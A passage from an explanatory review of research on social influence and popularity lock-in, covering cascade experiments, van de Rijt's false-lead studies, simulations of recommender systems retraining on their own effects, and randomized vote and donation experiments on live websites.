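The science-story experiment suggests that the short list alone does not explain the null result. Its list also had ten items, and social influence had a large effect, but each participant could read only one story. The effect seems to depend on how many of the options a person can try before choosing, which fits Krumme and colleagues' account that counts affect only the decision about what to try. The two experiments also differed in setting and subject matter, so the comparison is only suggestive.

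### From 48 songs to millions

Every Music Lab participant could see all 48 titles on one screen or by scrolling down one column. A music service has millions of songs, and most never appear in front of most listeners. The best songs in Music Lab may have done well partly because some people always found them. In the inverted worlds, the previously top song could recover because listeners still reached the bottom of the list. A song ranked 500,000th would need a search, a friend or a recommender system to give it the same chance. Salganik and colleagues expected that more songs would increase both inequality and unpredictability, but they did not test this.

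The value of U in a small market can't be used to forecast its value in a large one, because the highest possible value falls as songs are added, to 0.000002 with a million songs. U is an average, so it doesn't show whether the same songs would become hits if the market were run again, which is what matters when a few hits take most of the sales.

Music Lab also let people try songs for free before deciding whether to download them. Krumme and colleagues point out that people often have to pay for a book or film before sampling it, and that real markets constantly add new products. When trying a product costs money, popularity counts can affect what people buy, not just what they sample. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger outside their experiment because friends, critics and advertising add further pressure. Personalised lists could weaken this influence,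 because two users of the same service may never see the same chart.

Sorting by quality also gets harder as the number of items on a platform grows. To estimate a recommendation rate to within about ten percentage points, a site needs around 100 readers per item. For ten stories that is 1,000 readers, fewer than Abeliuk and colleagues recruited. For a million songs it is 100 million listens. A large service can easily collect that many, but most will go to songs that are already popular. To measure the quality of the others, the service has to deliberately show them to people before it has evidence that they are good.

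## Longer experiments: whether inferior winners last

Some inferior songs were still ahead when the Music Lab experiments ended. Researchers disagree about whether those leads would have lasted or disappeared through self-correction as more people chose songs.

An experimenter can find out whether an inferior winner lasts by running a market until the shares stop moving. A quicker way is to measure how strongly people respond to majorities of different sizes and work out from that where the shares would settle.

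### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the two-option model into a game. Six participants took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using and were paid for correct guesses. Each first drew a ball privately, which pointed to the right urn two times in three. Participants knew the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws. In 64% of 45 rounds, a cascade formed and held until the sixth person.

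Participants followed cascades less reliably than the model predicts. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2004), in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, report that participants whose ball contradicted a cascade went with the ball more than 25% of the time. Participants whose ball agreed with the cascade broke it nearly 5% of the time, so carelessness explains only a small part of the 25%. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people in cascades were weighing the probabilities, and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better.

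Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. If two people start a cascade and each later person has a 10% chance of breaking away, the cascade lasts to the end about 66% of the time in a group of six, but only 15% of the time in a group of 20. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran the game with 20 and 40 people. The ball each person drew pointed to the correct answer five times in nine in some versions of the game and six times in nine in others.

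| Accuracy of one ball | People in the sequence | Sequences | Sequences with one unbroken cascade | Average number of cascades | Average length of a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 choices |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 choices |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 choices |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 choices |

In the two-option model, practically every sequence has one cascade that lasts to the end, but this happened in only 25 of the 322 experimental sequences. About 84% of the people who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so a break gave later participants real information.

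These breaks improved the crowd's guesses, but slowly. When a correct cascade broke, a wrong one replaced it less than 6% of the time. When a wrong cascade broke, a correct one replaced it about 21% of the time, and otherwise the wrong cascade formed again.

Cascades also held much better when the balls were more accurate. In one extra session, with balls that were right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences of 20 people had an unbroken cascade. If people settle ties with their own signal, the formula implies that about one in ten such cascades would be wrong. Those would probably last as well as the correct ones.

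### Older studies under the same test

Lock-in requires later people to pick the leading option at least as often as earlier people did. Van de Rijt checked whether this happened in six earlier studies in which experimenters had made an option look popular although it was equal to or worse than the alternative.

The best-known experiments are Solomon Asch's studies of conformity in the 1950s. Participants had the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth. Before answering, they heard five to eight people, all secretly working for Asch, give the same wrong answer. Participants repeated that answer 37% of the time. When just one person gave the right answer before them, the figure fell to 9%.

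Van de Rijt points out that the error in Asch's experiment could not have sustained itself, though psychologists usually cite the result as proof of how strongly people conform. If real participants had kept answering one after another, most would have been correct from the start, and after the first correct answer nearly everyone would have been. Asch's 37% error rate was also towards the high end in a review of 133 similar experiments.

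The table gives van de Rijt's figures for four of the other studies.

| What people were choosing | Favoured option's share of earlier choices | Share of later choices it received |
|---|---|---|
| Which urn a ball came from (Goeree and colleagues), large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
| The same, smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petitions with over a million signatures or under 100 | 99% | 52% |
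| Crowdfunding projects with four early donations or one | 80% | 66% |
| Two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| A wine spoiled with vinegar or an unspoiled one | 88% | 17% |

The later share is lower than the earlier one in every row. That is strong evidence against a near-monopoly for the weaker option, but a smaller majority could still last. Most of these studies measured people's responses only to very lopsided majorities. The wine result, for example, would also fit a crowd in which 66% of people pick whichever wine is ahead, however small its lead. The leading wine would then keep about 66% of the choices forever. Van de Rijt acknowledges that the comparison of identical wines does not prove that the false lead would have disappeared.

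Music Lab, the sixth study, offers a better check because its worlds ran long enough to compare early choices with late ones. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads in half and calculated how closely each half's ranking matched the songs' appeal. He also calculated how close the match would be if people choosing independently had made the same number of downloads.

| | First half, average of eight worlds | Second half, average of eight worlds | Independent choosers, second half |
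|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2, songs sorted by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

In the first experiment, late downloads matched appeal almost as well as independent choices did. In the second, the match also improved overall but did not get as close. In one of its worlds the match got worse, falling from 0.52 to 0.46, because a song that was unremarkable elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that won all seven other worlds. Van de Rijt could not tell whether this was chance or a real exception.

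He also examined the inverted worlds, where Salganik and Watts had swapped the download counts of 24 pairs of songs. In 20 of those pairs the swap favoured the worse song, and in all 20 the better song gained on its rival in both worlds. Among the later half of participants, the song that had been first before the swap beat the formerly last one by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, but only by 75 to 74 in the other.

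### Seven choices run until they settled

Van de Rijt then ran an experiment designed to continue until the shares stopped changing. He recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They made seven choices between two options, such as two songs, two paintings or two film stars running for president. A pilot study had identified pairs that divided people fairly evenly but still had a clear favourite.

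Some participants chose without seeing any counts, while others saw how many earlier participants had picked each option. For one group that saw counts, the counts started at zero. For another, of about 3,500 people, van de Rijt gave the less appealing option a false lead of roughly 110 choices to 10. The table shows how many people in each group chose the less appealing option.

| Choice | No counts | Counts from zero | Counts with a false lead |
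|---|---|---|---|
| Houseware | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| Wallpaper | 40% | 45% | 41% |
| Visual test | 31% | 33% | 34% |
| Modern art | 38% | 44% | 40% |
| Music | 41% | 39% | 40% |
| Elections | 40% | 37% | 43% |
| Environmental ideas | 31% | 24% | 36% |

The better option won all 14 runs that showed counts. The false lead influenced people at first, and about half of the first 100 chose the less appealing option. But half is far less than 93%, so the lead shrank, and after 200 people a clear majority preferred the better option in all seven cases. By the end, most shares were within a few points of what people chose without counts.

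Van de Rijt notes that a false lead may last long enough before it is corrected for someone who manipulates the counts to profit from it. His result also applies only to moderately unequal pairs, since even the most evenly matched pair split 59 to 41 when people chose alone.

### Experiments in which early leads held

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) found in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* that early accidents can determine which side of an issue a political party takes. They asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. Each participant entered one of ten worlds. In eight of them, each statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely to agree with it and in red if Republicans had, while the other two gave no such information.

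The two parties did not differ significantly on any statement in the worlds without information. In the worlds with it, they often took opposite sides, but on 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For any two worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped sides was 49%.

The first ten people to respond mattered more than the parties' existing leanings. The gap between the parties among those ten people had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone after them, compared with 0.18 for the gap in the worlds without information. A second experiment, in which participants guessed their party's position as a game, gave very similar results.

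Several features of the design encouraged this. Macy and colleagues chose issues on which the parties had little existing disagreement, and the questions began "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". The colours also showed which party was ahead but not by how much. If ten Republicans in a row disagreed with a red statement, the text stayed the same red unless the lead changed. With visible counts, each disagreement would have weakened the signal a little.

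In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) asked people questions with right answers, such as which of two shapes was larger or who had painted a picture. In eight laboratory sessions, they compared groups that answered independently with groups that saw counts of earlier answers. On 25 questions that most people got right alone, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when groups answered independently and in 160 when they saw the counts.

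*When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute, explains that the crowd did worse even though seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate on average. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 60% of people know the answer to a question. In a large group answering independently, 60% are right, so the majority is nearly always right. If people copy each other, perhaps three groups in four end up 90% right and the fourth 90% wrong. The average person is now right 70% of the time, but the majority is wrong in a quarter of the groups.

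Frey and van de Rijt also ran groups of 100 people online. According to EUI, these groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions but never on difficult ones. Seeing others' answers did help on questions so hard that most people answering alone got them wrong. On those, majorities in the groups of 100 were right 30% of the time, compared with 9% for independent groups. The correct answer was the less appealing option, but a lucky early run of correct answers could lock a group into it.

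### Comparing the jump with the difference in appeal

Participants saw counts in both van de Rijt's experiment and Frey and van de Rijt's, but early leads vanished in the first and sometimes lasted in the second. The overall strength of influence does not explain the difference. A smooth logistic curve needs a b above 2 to allow lock-in, even between two equally appealing options. Frey and van de Rijt's estimates for their groups of 100 correspond to a b of about 1.2 for the first 50 people and 1.9 for the next 50.

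The marginal majority effect, M, offers a better explanation. Gelastopoulos and colleagues, including van de Rijt, estimated M for every question in the three experiments. They compared the chance that someone chose an option when it had 40–50% of earlier choices with the chance when it had 50–60%. They then checked whether M was larger than d, the difference in appeal, because in theory that is enough to make lock-in possible.

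| Experiment | Questions | Estimated jump, M | Less appealing side finished ahead in at least one world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Rijt | 7 | 0.07 to 0.23 for five questions | No questions |
| Macy and colleagues | 20 | 0.13 to 0.70 | 19 questions |
| Frey and van de Rijt | 30 | Above 0.15 for 8 of the 27 questions with enough data | About two fifths of questions |

In Macy and colleagues' experiment, M and d describe the gap between the two parties' chances of agreeing, so its jumps are on a different scale from the others. The "less appealing side" is the party that was less likely to agree when people chose independently.

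In van de Rijt's experiment, d ranged from about 0.19 to 0.38 and was always larger than M. Gelastopoulos and colleagues think some of his pairs would probably have locked in if the options had been closer in appeal. Across all three experiments, the less appealing side finished ahead at least once in 27 of the 28 questions where M was larger than d, but in only 5 of the 29 where M was smaller.

These counts slightly overstate how well the rule works, because Gelastopoulos and colleagues used the same worlds to estimate M and to look for lock-in. When they used separate worlds for the two steps, excluding van de Rijt's experiment because it had too few worlds, lock-in still appeared in 81% of the questions where M was larger than d and in only 20% of the others.

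The evidence has other weaknesses. At least half of the 28 questions come from Macy and colleagues, whose coloured text created a jump by design. In the other two experiments, a steep but smooth rise around 50% would look the same as a true jump. Gelastopoulos and colleagues also counted any final majority as lock-in, but the worlds had only about 100 people in one experiment and 220 in the other, so some of those majorities might have disappeared with more people.

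The size of the jump seems to depend on how confident people are. In Frey and van de Rijt's experiment, it was largest for geometry questions, smaller for art and smallest for comparing shapes, which needs no special knowledge. It also tended to be small for van de Rijt's questions of taste. Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland found that people copied more on harder tasks and in larger groups. An early accident is therefore most likely to last when people can't judge the options for themselves and the options are nearly equal in appeal.

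### When people see only some of the options

In all the experiments described so far, participants could choose the less popular option as easily as the popular one. Ranked feeds and search results often hide unpopular options altogether. Van de Rijt tested a simple version of this hiding with an extra group of about 550 people, using the same seven choices and the same false lead.

Each person in this group was linked to two randomly picked earlier choosers and saw only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the computer automatically recorded it for the new person. When 93% of earlier choosers have option A, the computer shows both options to only 13% of people and assigns A to 86%.

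If p is the probability that someone who sees both options picks A, and x is A's current share, the next recorded choice is A with probability

x² + 2x(1 − x)p

This is greater than x whenever p is greater than one half. So A's share grows, however large it is, if more than half of the few people with a real choice pick A. With both options always visible, a 93% share can grow only if more than 93% of people pick A.

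The less appealing option passed this lower threshold in two of the seven cases. Among people who saw both options, 54% chose it in the election question and 55% chose it for environmental ideas. Van de Rijt counts both as lock-in, but the figures are close enough to half that a longer run might have reversed one of them. In the other five cases, between 35% and 43% chose it, so its lead was shrinking, but very slowly. If 42% of people who see both options pick A, the next recorded choice still goes to A 92% of the time.

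Social influence was still necessary for these two results, because without counts only 40% and 31% of people chose those options. Van de Rijt concludes that the main cause of lock-in is usually restricted access to the alternatives rather than people's wish to follow the crowd.

Music Lab's sorted list restricted people much less. A song in tenth place was nearly as visible as the one in ninth, so a slightly better song could climb the list one place at a time.

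## Simulations of recommender systems trained on their own effects

Most artificial markets used a fixed rule, such as sorting by downloads, but the recommender systems on large platforms keep retraining on users' responses. A real platform has only one history, so researchers have built simulated platforms, where software stands in for the users and the system can retrain for years of simulated time.

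### One cycle, and one extra play

The feedback loop has five steps:

1. **Log.** The platform records what each user clicked, played or bought.
2. **Train.** Developers fit a model to the log that predicts how likely each user is to choose each item.
3. **Rank.** The system sorts the items by those predictions.
4. **Show.** The user sees the top few, perhaps 20 out of 10,000.
5. **Log again.** The user chooses mostly from those 20, and the platform adds the choice to the data for the next training.

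The log of users' choices does not separate what people like from what they happened to see. If a user never played a song, she may dislike it or may never have come across it. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this mixture algorithmic confounding. It also distorts testing, because developers often check a new system by how well it predicts past choices that they held back from training. This test favours systems that resemble the one that was running when people made those choices.

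Suppose a podcast site has two new shows, North and South. Visitors play North 22% of the time they see it, and South 25% of the time. The site tries each show on 20 visitors and estimates its rate as plays divided by showings. It then gives the next 1,000 showings to the show with the higher estimate, or splits them if the estimates tie. The table compares two histories that differ by one play during the trial. After the trial, visitors play North at exactly 22% and South at exactly 25%.

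| | No extra play | One extra play of North |
|---|---|---|
| Trial plays, North and South | 4 and 4 | 5 and 4 |
| Next 1,000 showings | 500 each | All North |
| Plays from those showings | North 110, South 125 | North 220 |
| New estimate for North | 21.9% | 22.1% |
| New estimate for South | 24.8% | 20% |
| Show the site favours from then on | South | North |

In the second history, the site has an accurate estimate for North, but its estimate for South stays five points too low because the site never shows South again. Retraining more often would not help, since all the new data is about North. If the trial had made South look too good, the site would have shown it, collected more data and corrected the mistake, so only estimates that are too low persist. This is lock-in, because North keeps its majority despite being the less appealing show.

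### More alike, and hard to reverse

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At every step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item. Users weighed an item's value to them against its place in the list, so they chose the second item over the first only if it was at least about 1.7 times as valuable. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that ranked them by their true value to each user, averaging the results over ten runs.

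Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users were with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number chosen by at least one of them. If Ann and Bob have each watched ten films, five of them the same, their index is 5/15, or about 0.33. People with the same tastes should end up with some of the same films, so the researchers looked only at similarity beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

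When the systems were trained only once, users became slightly more similar than they would have been under an ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When the systems were retrained at every step, all four common systems made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and this gap kept growing without making users' choices more useful. Recommending popular items increased similarity the most across the whole population. Users who lost the most value relative to the ideal tended to be the most similar to their nearest neighbour. Similarity may not have caused the loss, because a system with a poor estimate of someone's tastes could produce both.

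An earlier simulation, in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015), tested whether a platform could undo the effects by changing its algorithm. It started from real film ratings by 943 users of MovieLens, a recommendation site, and 1,014 users of Netflix. At each step, every user dropped their oldest film and picked a new one, often from a list of 20 recommendations. The researchers tuned the recommender to favour popular or obscure films and ran each version until the distribution of popularity settled.

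| | Gini coefficient, MovieLens | Gini coefficient, Netflix |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Recommender favouring popular films | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Recommender favouring obscure films | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Zeng and colleagues then switched between the two versions. A market that had become equal turned fully unequal once the recommender favoured popular films, but switching the other way undid only part of the inequality. This dependence on the past, which physicists call hysteresis, arises here because the recommender treats two films as similar if the same people have watched both. A film that has lost all its viewers shares none with any other film, so the recommender cannot suggest it to anyone.

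The recommender that favoured popular films could also concentrate attention more than users who chose films in proportion to their popularity. Its list of 20 left out nearly every film, while those users occasionally picked an obscure one.

### Whether the same items win again

These results do not show that the winners are arbitrary, because a concentrated market could have the same hits in every rerun. Burghardt and Lerman (2022) tested whether the hits change in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, running the same simulated platform ten times at each setting.

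Their method uses two models, a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher contains the true preferences of 4,000 simulated users over 200 items and determines which items they accept. The student is the recommender, which has to infer those preferences from the users' choices, and these choices become its new training data. Because the researchers know the true preferences, they can measure the student's errors exactly, which nobody can do on a real platform. They can also vary human bias, the extent to which things other than preference affect a user's choices.

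After 100 steps, Burghardt and Lerman calculated how strongly the items' popularity correlated between runs. A high correlation means that the same items become popular every time. The correlation was low when the student always recommended the items it rated highest and human bias was strong. Under those conditions, the student's early mistakes determine what users see. Biased users accept some of the mistaken recommendations, and the student then treats those choices as evidence of their tastes.

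Among the simulations of retrained recommenders, this is the closest equivalent to Music Lab's parallel worlds. It shows that the overall pattern of popularity can depend on accidents, but a correlation over 200 items does not measure how often the top item changes.

### Does each person's variety rise or fall?

Retraining might narrow the market as a whole while broadening what each person buys. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. Simulated customers bought on the same days and in the same quantities as the real ones. Each purchase had a set probability, called the adoption rate, of coming from a list of 20 recommendations; otherwise the customer chose independently. The recommenders retrained every simulated month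 for two years.

The researchers calculated a Gini coefficient for each customer, across the categories that customer had bought. At the end of the two years, the average was 11% to 35% lower when customers always followed recommendations than when they never did, so individual customers spread their purchases more evenly. But for most recommenders, the Gini coefficient for the whole market rose, by up to 28%.

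LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of who bought what, made customers' purchases up to 110% more similar because it recommended only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate recommender in the test, made purchases up to 33% less similar.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, the same group (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reconsidered the result for individuals. They ran eight recommenders on data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. As before, more adoption generally meant more individual variety at the end of two years. But within each simulated market, individual variety fell over the months at every adoption rate. An example with invented Gini coefficients shows how both can be true.

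| | Start | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Customers never follow recommendations | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Customers always follow them | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the final column, customers who follow recommendations have the more varied purchases. Along each row, variety falls.

Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in calling the apparent gain illusory. Comparing adoption rates is the right way to measure the recommender's effect, and in their simulation the recommender usually left individuals with more variety than they would have had without it. Variety also declined over time when nobody followed recommendations, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. Part of the decline may be arithmetic, because the measure covers everything a person has ever bought. Someone who has bought coffee, soap and batteries once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, which rises as soon as they buy more coffee, even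 if their habits haven't changed.

Recommenders can also spread choices more evenly without leading people to new items. On Last.fm, SpectralCF mostly moved listeners' attention among artists they already played. On Amazon, the same system raised the market's Gini coefficient from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Similarity among Amazon customers more than doubled with three of the eight systems, while on Last.fm it never rose by more than about 15%.

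Recent simulations replace the formula for users' choices with a language model. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), each simulated shopper has a profile that a language model wrote from a real Amazon customer's history. The shopper sees five products, picks one and gives a reason. The study simulates 4,905 shoppers for office products and 19,412 for toys, and retrains the recommenders after each of 15 rounds.

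Yang and colleagues compared two conventional recommenders, which score every product, with two generative ones, which generate a short code identifying a product. Among people shopping for office products, the average overlap between two people's recommendations ended at 0.22 and 0.14 for the conventional systems, and at 0.11 and 0.06 for the generative ones. The researchers conclude that generative systems are generally less prone to narrowing, though the figures for toys are less favourable to them.

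| Recommender | Type | Gini coefficient for toys, round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.903 | 0.916 |

The generative systems changed less than the conventional ones, but they concentrated recommendations on few toys from the start and were still more concentrated at the end. The generative models also narrowed internally. In TIGER's recommendations for office products, the ten most common opening codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last.

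### Remedies and what they cost

The podcast site could correct its mistake by picking the show at random for 10% of its showings. South would then get about 50 of the next 1,000 showings and about 12 plays. This would raise the site's estimate of South's play rate to nearly 24%, above North's 22%, and the site would switch to South. Bad luck could delay the switch but not prevent it indefinitely. After the switch, the site would lose 1.5 plays out of 250 per 1,000 showings by showing North at random 50 times. If most of the catalogue were unappealing and visitors played a random show only 5% of the time, the site would lose 20 plays, or 8%.

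Deliberately showing uncertain items is called exploration. In Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, adding random recommendations reduced the student's errors and increased the number of items users chose, because the student learned about preferences it would otherwise have missed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). In their model, a user's interests can drift to an extreme, and a perfectly accurate recommender often speeds this up. The best remedies they found were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items at a steady rate or faster.

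To keep inequality at its original level, Zeng and colleagues had to tune the recommender away from popular films, which lowered its precision by 17% on MovieLens and 12% on Netflix. Precision here is the share of recommended films that users had chosen in held-back data. Earlier recommendations may have influenced those choices, so the test probably favours popular films and may overstate what users would lose.

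Developers can also adjust the training data instead of the recommendations. Chaney and colleagues tried weighting logged choices to correct for what the system had shown. In a preliminary test with repeated retraining, this made choices more useful and less alike.

Exploration can be more efficient if it follows a plan. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, simulate viewers who all agree on which creators are better and who follow a new creator only if that creator is better than everyone they already follow. A viewer who sees the best creator first will therefore never follow the second best.

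Their solution is to show every possible ordered pair of creators to equally large groups. Suppose there are three creators, Ada, Ben and Cy, from best to worst, and one viewer sees each of the six ordered pairs. Every creator comes first for two viewers and gains two followers. Ada gains two more from the viewers who see her second, Ben gains one more from the viewer who sees him after Cy, and Cy gains no more. The totals are 4, 3 and 2, which matches the order of quality.

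Jaoua and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations of 100 creators and 49,500 viewers. An outcome counted as fair to the fifth-best creator, for example, if that creator ended up among the five most followed. With the ordered pairs, every creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs. The worst-off creator got one in 57% of runs with recommendations by popularity alone and in 58% with random recommendations. Viewers found good creators just as quickly with the ordered pairs.

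The method works best on a new platform. In simulations that started from real MovieLens histories, its advantage disappeared once about 5% of the history was in place. Existing history can also make some mistakes permanent. For example, if everyone already follows the best and third-best creators, nobody will ever follow the second best, whatever the system recommends. The method also requires a small catalogue, because a million items would make about a trillion ordered pairs.

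### What the simulated users assume

Every result depends on a rule for how people choose.

| Simulation | How users choose | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | By an item's value to them and its place in the list | Changing tastes, repeat choices |
| Zeng and colleagues | From recommendations with a set probability, otherwise by popularity or at random | Personal taste when choosing independently |
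| Barlacchi and colleagues | From recommendations with a set probability, otherwise mostly among popular and familiar items | Price, brand loyalty |
| Yang and colleagues | A language model picks one of five recommended items | Buying nothing, searching elsewhere |
| Jaoua and colleagues | Follow only creators better than all those they follow | Differences in taste |

Some of these rules partly determine the results. In both of Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, a customer who ignores the recommendations still draws 40% of the options from the most popular items and another 40% from past purchases, so some concentration would occur without any recommender. Shoppers in Yang and colleagues' simulation must take one of the five products on offer in every round, so the recommender influences them more than it would real shoppers, who can leave. The 2026 paper by Barlacchi and colleagues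 cites a 2020 comparison in which replacing one standard model of user choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity.

Starting from real purchase data does not solve this problem, because the data don't show what people would have bought after seeing a different list. Yang and colleagues did not check their simulated shoppers' choices against real ones, and they ran each configuration only once. They warn against treating the size of their effects as an estimate for real platforms. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), a critique of the field, argues that results are hard to compare or replicate because researchers use varied methods and describe them incompletely.

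A simulation can isolate a cause because a researcher can change one thing, such as how often the system explores, and hold everything else fixed, but the size of the effect depends on numbers the researcher has to supply. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated Amazon market, the Gini coefficient is 0.71 if customers never follow SpectralCF's recommendations and 0.95 if they always do. To place a real shop between those figures, a researcher would have to measure how often its customers follow recommendations and what they would have bought otherwise. The standard method is a controlled experiment on real users, though *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that a company can run only a few such experiments at once and that the results may not hold as conditions change.

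## Experiments and natural experiments on live platforms

Simulated users follow rules that researchers wrote. To learn how much a count, a position or a recommendation influences real people, researchers have given small successes to randomly chosen items on live websites and tracked what happened next. If those items later do better than the others, the difference can be attributed to the early success, because chance alone decided which items received it.

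### A single random vote

*Social influence bias* (2013), by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor, tested the effect of a single early vote on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *how online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers randomly gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone.

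The next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up. These comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to end with a very high rating. The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news, and the researchers could not explain why. It also depended on whether the comment came from a friend or an enemy of the reader.

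False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but they attracted even more up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting them. The review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes the net effect as slightly positive and not statistically significant. Readers on this site therefore corrected false down-votes but not false up-votes. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab experimenters, told MIT News that a general tendency to vote positively on this site might explain the asymmetry.

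On a site where most votes are positive, a false vote could raise scores just by bringing in more voters, without changing anyone's opinion. Taylor (2013), in the *Science* paper on social influence bias, writes that the false votes did increase turnout, but that the team found little sign that they changed which kinds of people voted, and that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect. In Music Lab, by contrast, Krumme and colleagues concluded that counts affected only which songs people tried. Readers don't have to decide separately whether to try a comment, because it is short and already on the screen.

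Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit, where a vote can change both a comment's score and its position. The earlier site listed comments by time, so a vote could change only the score. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and a new comment and randomly upvoted, downvoted or did not vote on each. It recorded their scores four days later, and Glenski and Weninger subtracted the program's votes before comparing the scores.

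| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Average effect of one up-vote | 11% higher score | No clear change |
| Average effect of one down-vote | 5% lower score | 37% lower score |

On Reddit, an unlucky start did last, possibly because of how the site ranks comments. It shows only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so a comment that drops early may disappear from view, and readers can't correct a score they never see. Van de Rijt's laboratory test of hidden options was consistent with this explanation. But the two sites also had different users, so the ranking is only one possible explanation.

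A few enormous scores dominate Reddit's averages, so the difference between boosted and ordinary posts is hard to see unless the top 1% is left out. An extra up-vote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. If ten posts in 1,000 would reach that score anyway, the extra vote raises the number to between 12 and 13, and nearly all boosted posts still fall short.

### Gifts on four websites

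In 2014 Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil published experiments on four websites. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, quotes their main results. On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, the researchers donated to 100 of 200 new projects that had no donors yet. Of the projects that received this gift, 70% later attracted another donor, compared with 39% of the projects that did not receive it.

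The other gifts were a "very helpful" rating for product reviews on Epinions, a dozen signatures for petitions on Change.org, and an award for some of Wikipedia's most active editors. The table shows only what other users added afterwards, not the gift itself.

| Website | Sample | Average later success without a gift | With a gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 200 projects | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
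| Epinions | 305 reviews | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Change.org | 200 petitions | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

The petition result could be chance. The Wikipedia editors who received an award had collected noticeably more awards from fellow editors a month later.

The Wikipedia result may reflect encouragement rather than popularity. An earlier experiment on the same site, *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave editors "barnstars", which are awards that editors present to one another. Twelve of the recipients later received more barnstars, compared with two editors in the control group. But the recipients' median productivity was also 60% higher than the control group's, and the gap lasted for the 90 days of the study, which suggests that the award encouraged them to do more work.

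The gaps lasted as long as the researchers watched. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* reports that each gift multiplied the later rate of success by a mostly stable factor. The Pólya urn behaves this way. Adding a red ball to an urn with one red and one blue raises the expected share of red from 1/2 to 2/3, where it stays however many draws follow. The paper also cites a similar pattern in a natural experiment. In a European grant competition, applicants who scored just above the funding line later won money at roughly twice the rate of those just below it.

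Larger gifts did not bring proportionally larger benefits. In a second Kickstarter experiment, projects received nothing, one donation of 1% of their goal, or four such donations from separate donors. Other donors then contributed to 32%, 74% and 87% of the projects, respectively. The first donation added 42 percentage points, while the next three together added 13, an increase small enough to be due to chance. This measure slightly exaggerates the diminishing returns, because a project that already has a 74% chance of finding a donor can't gain another 42 points. Still, Yong (2014), in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, reports the same pattern on Epinions, where four ratings did little more than one.

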